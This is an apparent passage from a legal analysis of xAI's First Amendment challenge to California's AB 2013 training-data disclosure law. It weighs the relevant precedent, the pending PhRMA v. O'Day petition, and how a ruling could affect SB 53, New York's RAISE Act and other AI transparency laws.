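A reversal under strict scrutiny would require the judges to find a way around *Stolfi*. xAI suggests one in its Supreme Court brief. It says the *Stolfi* panel accepted that laws forcing companies to address consumers directly will presumably face strict scrutiny if the speech falls outside the traditional definition of commercial speech. The judges could limit *Stolfi* to reports that companies file with a government agency, and treat AB 2013 like the social media law in *X Corp.*

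But the companies in *X Corp.* also had to file their reports with the state, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. The content of the reports, rather than their audience, can therefore explain why those in *Stolfi* were commercial speech and those in *X Corp.* were not. The disclosures AB 2013 requires are closer in content to the reports in *Stolfi*.

A reversal under *Central Hudson* would be easier to reconcile with precedent. The judges could accept that the summaries are commercial speech and still hold that California has not shown a reasonable fit. They might block enforcement only for models that are no longer available, or only if the state demands more than a general description. California's legislature could fix those defects by amending the law.

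Either way, the injunction would probably protect only xAI. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said federal judges likely lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to publish their summaries, though they could file their own lawsuits and cite the Ninth Circuit's opinion.

The first *X Corp.* ruling also concerned only a preliminary injunction, but it effectively ended the law's reporting requirements on the disputed categories of content. California settled in February 2025, agreed not to enforce them, and paid about $345,000 toward X's legal fees. A strict-scrutiny ruling for xAI could lead to a similar settlement.

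### The Supreme Court petition

The Supreme Court may overturn *Stolfi*. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, asked the Court to review the decision. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018, after the current director of the Oregon agency that collects the reports.

SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) sets out the petition's two questions. The first is whether a reporting law gets and passes intermediate scrutiny as long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. The second concerns trade secrets. The *Stolfi* panel thought that companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect disclosure rules, which made it hard for them to claim that Oregon had taken their property.

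xAI supports PhRMA on both questions. On the second, it points out that pesticide makers were heavily regulated too, and that the Supreme Court still protected some of their expectations in *Monsanto*. This part of *Stolfi* threatens xAI less than it threatens drug companies, since few rules specific to AI existed when xAI began work in 2023.

The justices have shown some interest. The Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first declined to respond. On 30 March, four days after xAI filed its brief, the Court asked for a response anyway. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that on 22 June the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, for an opinion on whether to take the case.

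Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, says that the Supreme Court asks for the Solicitor General's views on about a dozen petitions a term and eventually accepts 70 to 75% of them. That share looks high, since a 2009 study by David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell put it at about a third. Even a third is far above the usual rate of around one petition in a hundred.

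The Solicitor General's recommendation is hard to predict. The federal government runs many disclosure programs, from drug labels to company financial reports, and a broad ruling for PhRMA could endanger them. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information.

The petition appears to be still pending. Georgetown Law's page tracking *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* listed no outcome in September 2026, and neither the Solicitor General's brief nor a ruling seems to have come out by early December. If the justices accept the case by mid-January, they could decide it by summer 2027, but if they accept it later, they might not decide it until 2028.

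Even if the justices take the case, *Stolfi* binds the panel until they decide it. The Supreme Court docket shows that No. 25A806 was PhRMA's request for more time to file its petition, which Justice Elena Kagan granted in January. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mistakenly described it to the Ninth Circuit as a pending "stay application," which would be a request to suspend the ruling.

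The panel could also wait for the Supreme Court. If the panel rules for California first and the Supreme Court then rejects *Stolfi*, xAI could ask the justices to send its case back for reconsideration, or ask Bernal for a new injunction.

But a decision in the Oregon case may not settle xAI's. An Oregon regulation requires drug companies to provide "a narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind a price increase, as Morgan quotes it. This is far more explanation than most of AB 2013 requires. The justices could reject the Oregon requirement without affecting requirements to disclose ordinary facts about a product.

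Oregon could also win on grounds that do not help California. The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes Oregon's law as requiring companies to "file reports with the government". If the Court upheld the law for that reason, xAI could still argue that California's law is different because it makes companies speak directly to the public.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

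California and New York have also passed laws about the most powerful AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of these models to publish information about each new one. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving certain dangers, such as the model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

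New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar requirements, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Their advice to legislators is to ask for facts and avoid asking for judgments, and by that standard the two laws are mixed.

| What a developer must state | Closer to a dataset fact or a risk judgment? |
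|---|---|
| When it released a model, which languages the model supports, and whether it produces text, images or something else | Fact |
| The model's intended uses and any restrictions on them | Mostly fact, much like AB 2013's question about purpose |
| How far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments | Fact |
| What happened in a safety incident | Mostly fact, though the developer must judge whether the incident was serious enough to report |
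| How it protects its models from theft | Fact, if it describes measures already in place |
| What level of capability it would treat as a catastrophic risk | Judgment |
| What its risk assessments concluded, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Judgment, based partly on test results |

The items in the first three rows should be about as safe as AB 2013. If the panel holds that facts about a model are commercial speech, developers will find it hard to challenge a requirement to state a release date. If it holds that they are not, even these items could face strict scrutiny.

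The last two rows look more like the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, because a company would have to give its opinion on a danger that the state has defined. Some AI researchers doubt that a model could escape its developer's control, but a large developer that shares their doubts must still explain how it assesses the possibility. It could compare itself to the companies in the weedkiller case, which objected to a warning that many scientists disputed.

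That comparison has limits. California wrote the cancer warning, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and reach their own conclusions. For the reports about children, businesses had to judge whether other people's speech was harmful, a requirement Sokhansanj and Arnold connect to fears of censorship. A report on whether a model can help someone make a weapon is closer to a safety test of the company's own product.

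SB 53 would also be easier to defend if it faced a stricter test. Preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than helping people choose a chatbot. The law also poses less risk to trade secrets, since Sokhansanj points out that developers may remove them from what they publish. California could therefore lose on AB 2013 and still have a reasonable defense of SB 53, even under strict scrutiny. The state would have more difficulty arguing that the risk reports are commercial speech, because they warn the public at large, including people who will never use the model.

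New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so the panel's decision would not bind judges there. The federal appeals court in New York has shown some sympathy for factual disclosures, saying in a passage of *Volokh v. James* quoted by Legal Advocates that requiring an advertiser to state plain facts about the terms of its services is not controversial. That helps New York defend the factual items in the RAISE Act, but it doesn't clearly extend to a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, which is not a term of service.

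### How far a broad ruling could reach

California's supporters also worry about other laws. Transformer lists Illinois's SB 315 among those a broad ruling for xAI could affect. A bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a company could use the same reasoning to challenge the bill if it passed.

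Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, said governing AI will become "significantly harder" if companies can use the First Amendment to withhold basic facts about their products. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low". He was more concerned that, if xAI did win, states and Congress could lose public transparency as a way of regulating AI.

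These fears are reasonable if the court rules that facts about a product are not commercial speech, or that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertisements. But not every loss for California would justify them. A ruling that the state can't demand summaries of abandoned models, for example, would barely affect SB 53.

Business groups have the opposite fear. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports PhRMA's petition, agrees with xAI that *Stolfi* lets states demand almost anything. He warns that any industry could be targeted if enough voters dislike it. He calls disclosure a legislator's "favorite tool" because it costs the government little and voters never see what companies pay to comply. xAI adds that a state could ask for employees' internal discussions about whether a product will succeed.

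Morgan is right that disclosure can be more burdensome than it looks. But the panel could rule for California and still limit its ruling to facts that bear on a product's quality or risks, which would leave out private deliberations. The danger Morgan describes would be real if the judges said that consumers' interest in a fact is always enough to justify requiring its disclosure.

A broad win for xAI could also lead to regulation that AI companies like less. Legal Advocates calls disclosure the "lightest touch" available to a government. If states can't require developers to describe their models, they may try to require safety tests or licenses before release. Those rules regulate conduct more than speech, so the First Amendment would give developers less protection against them.
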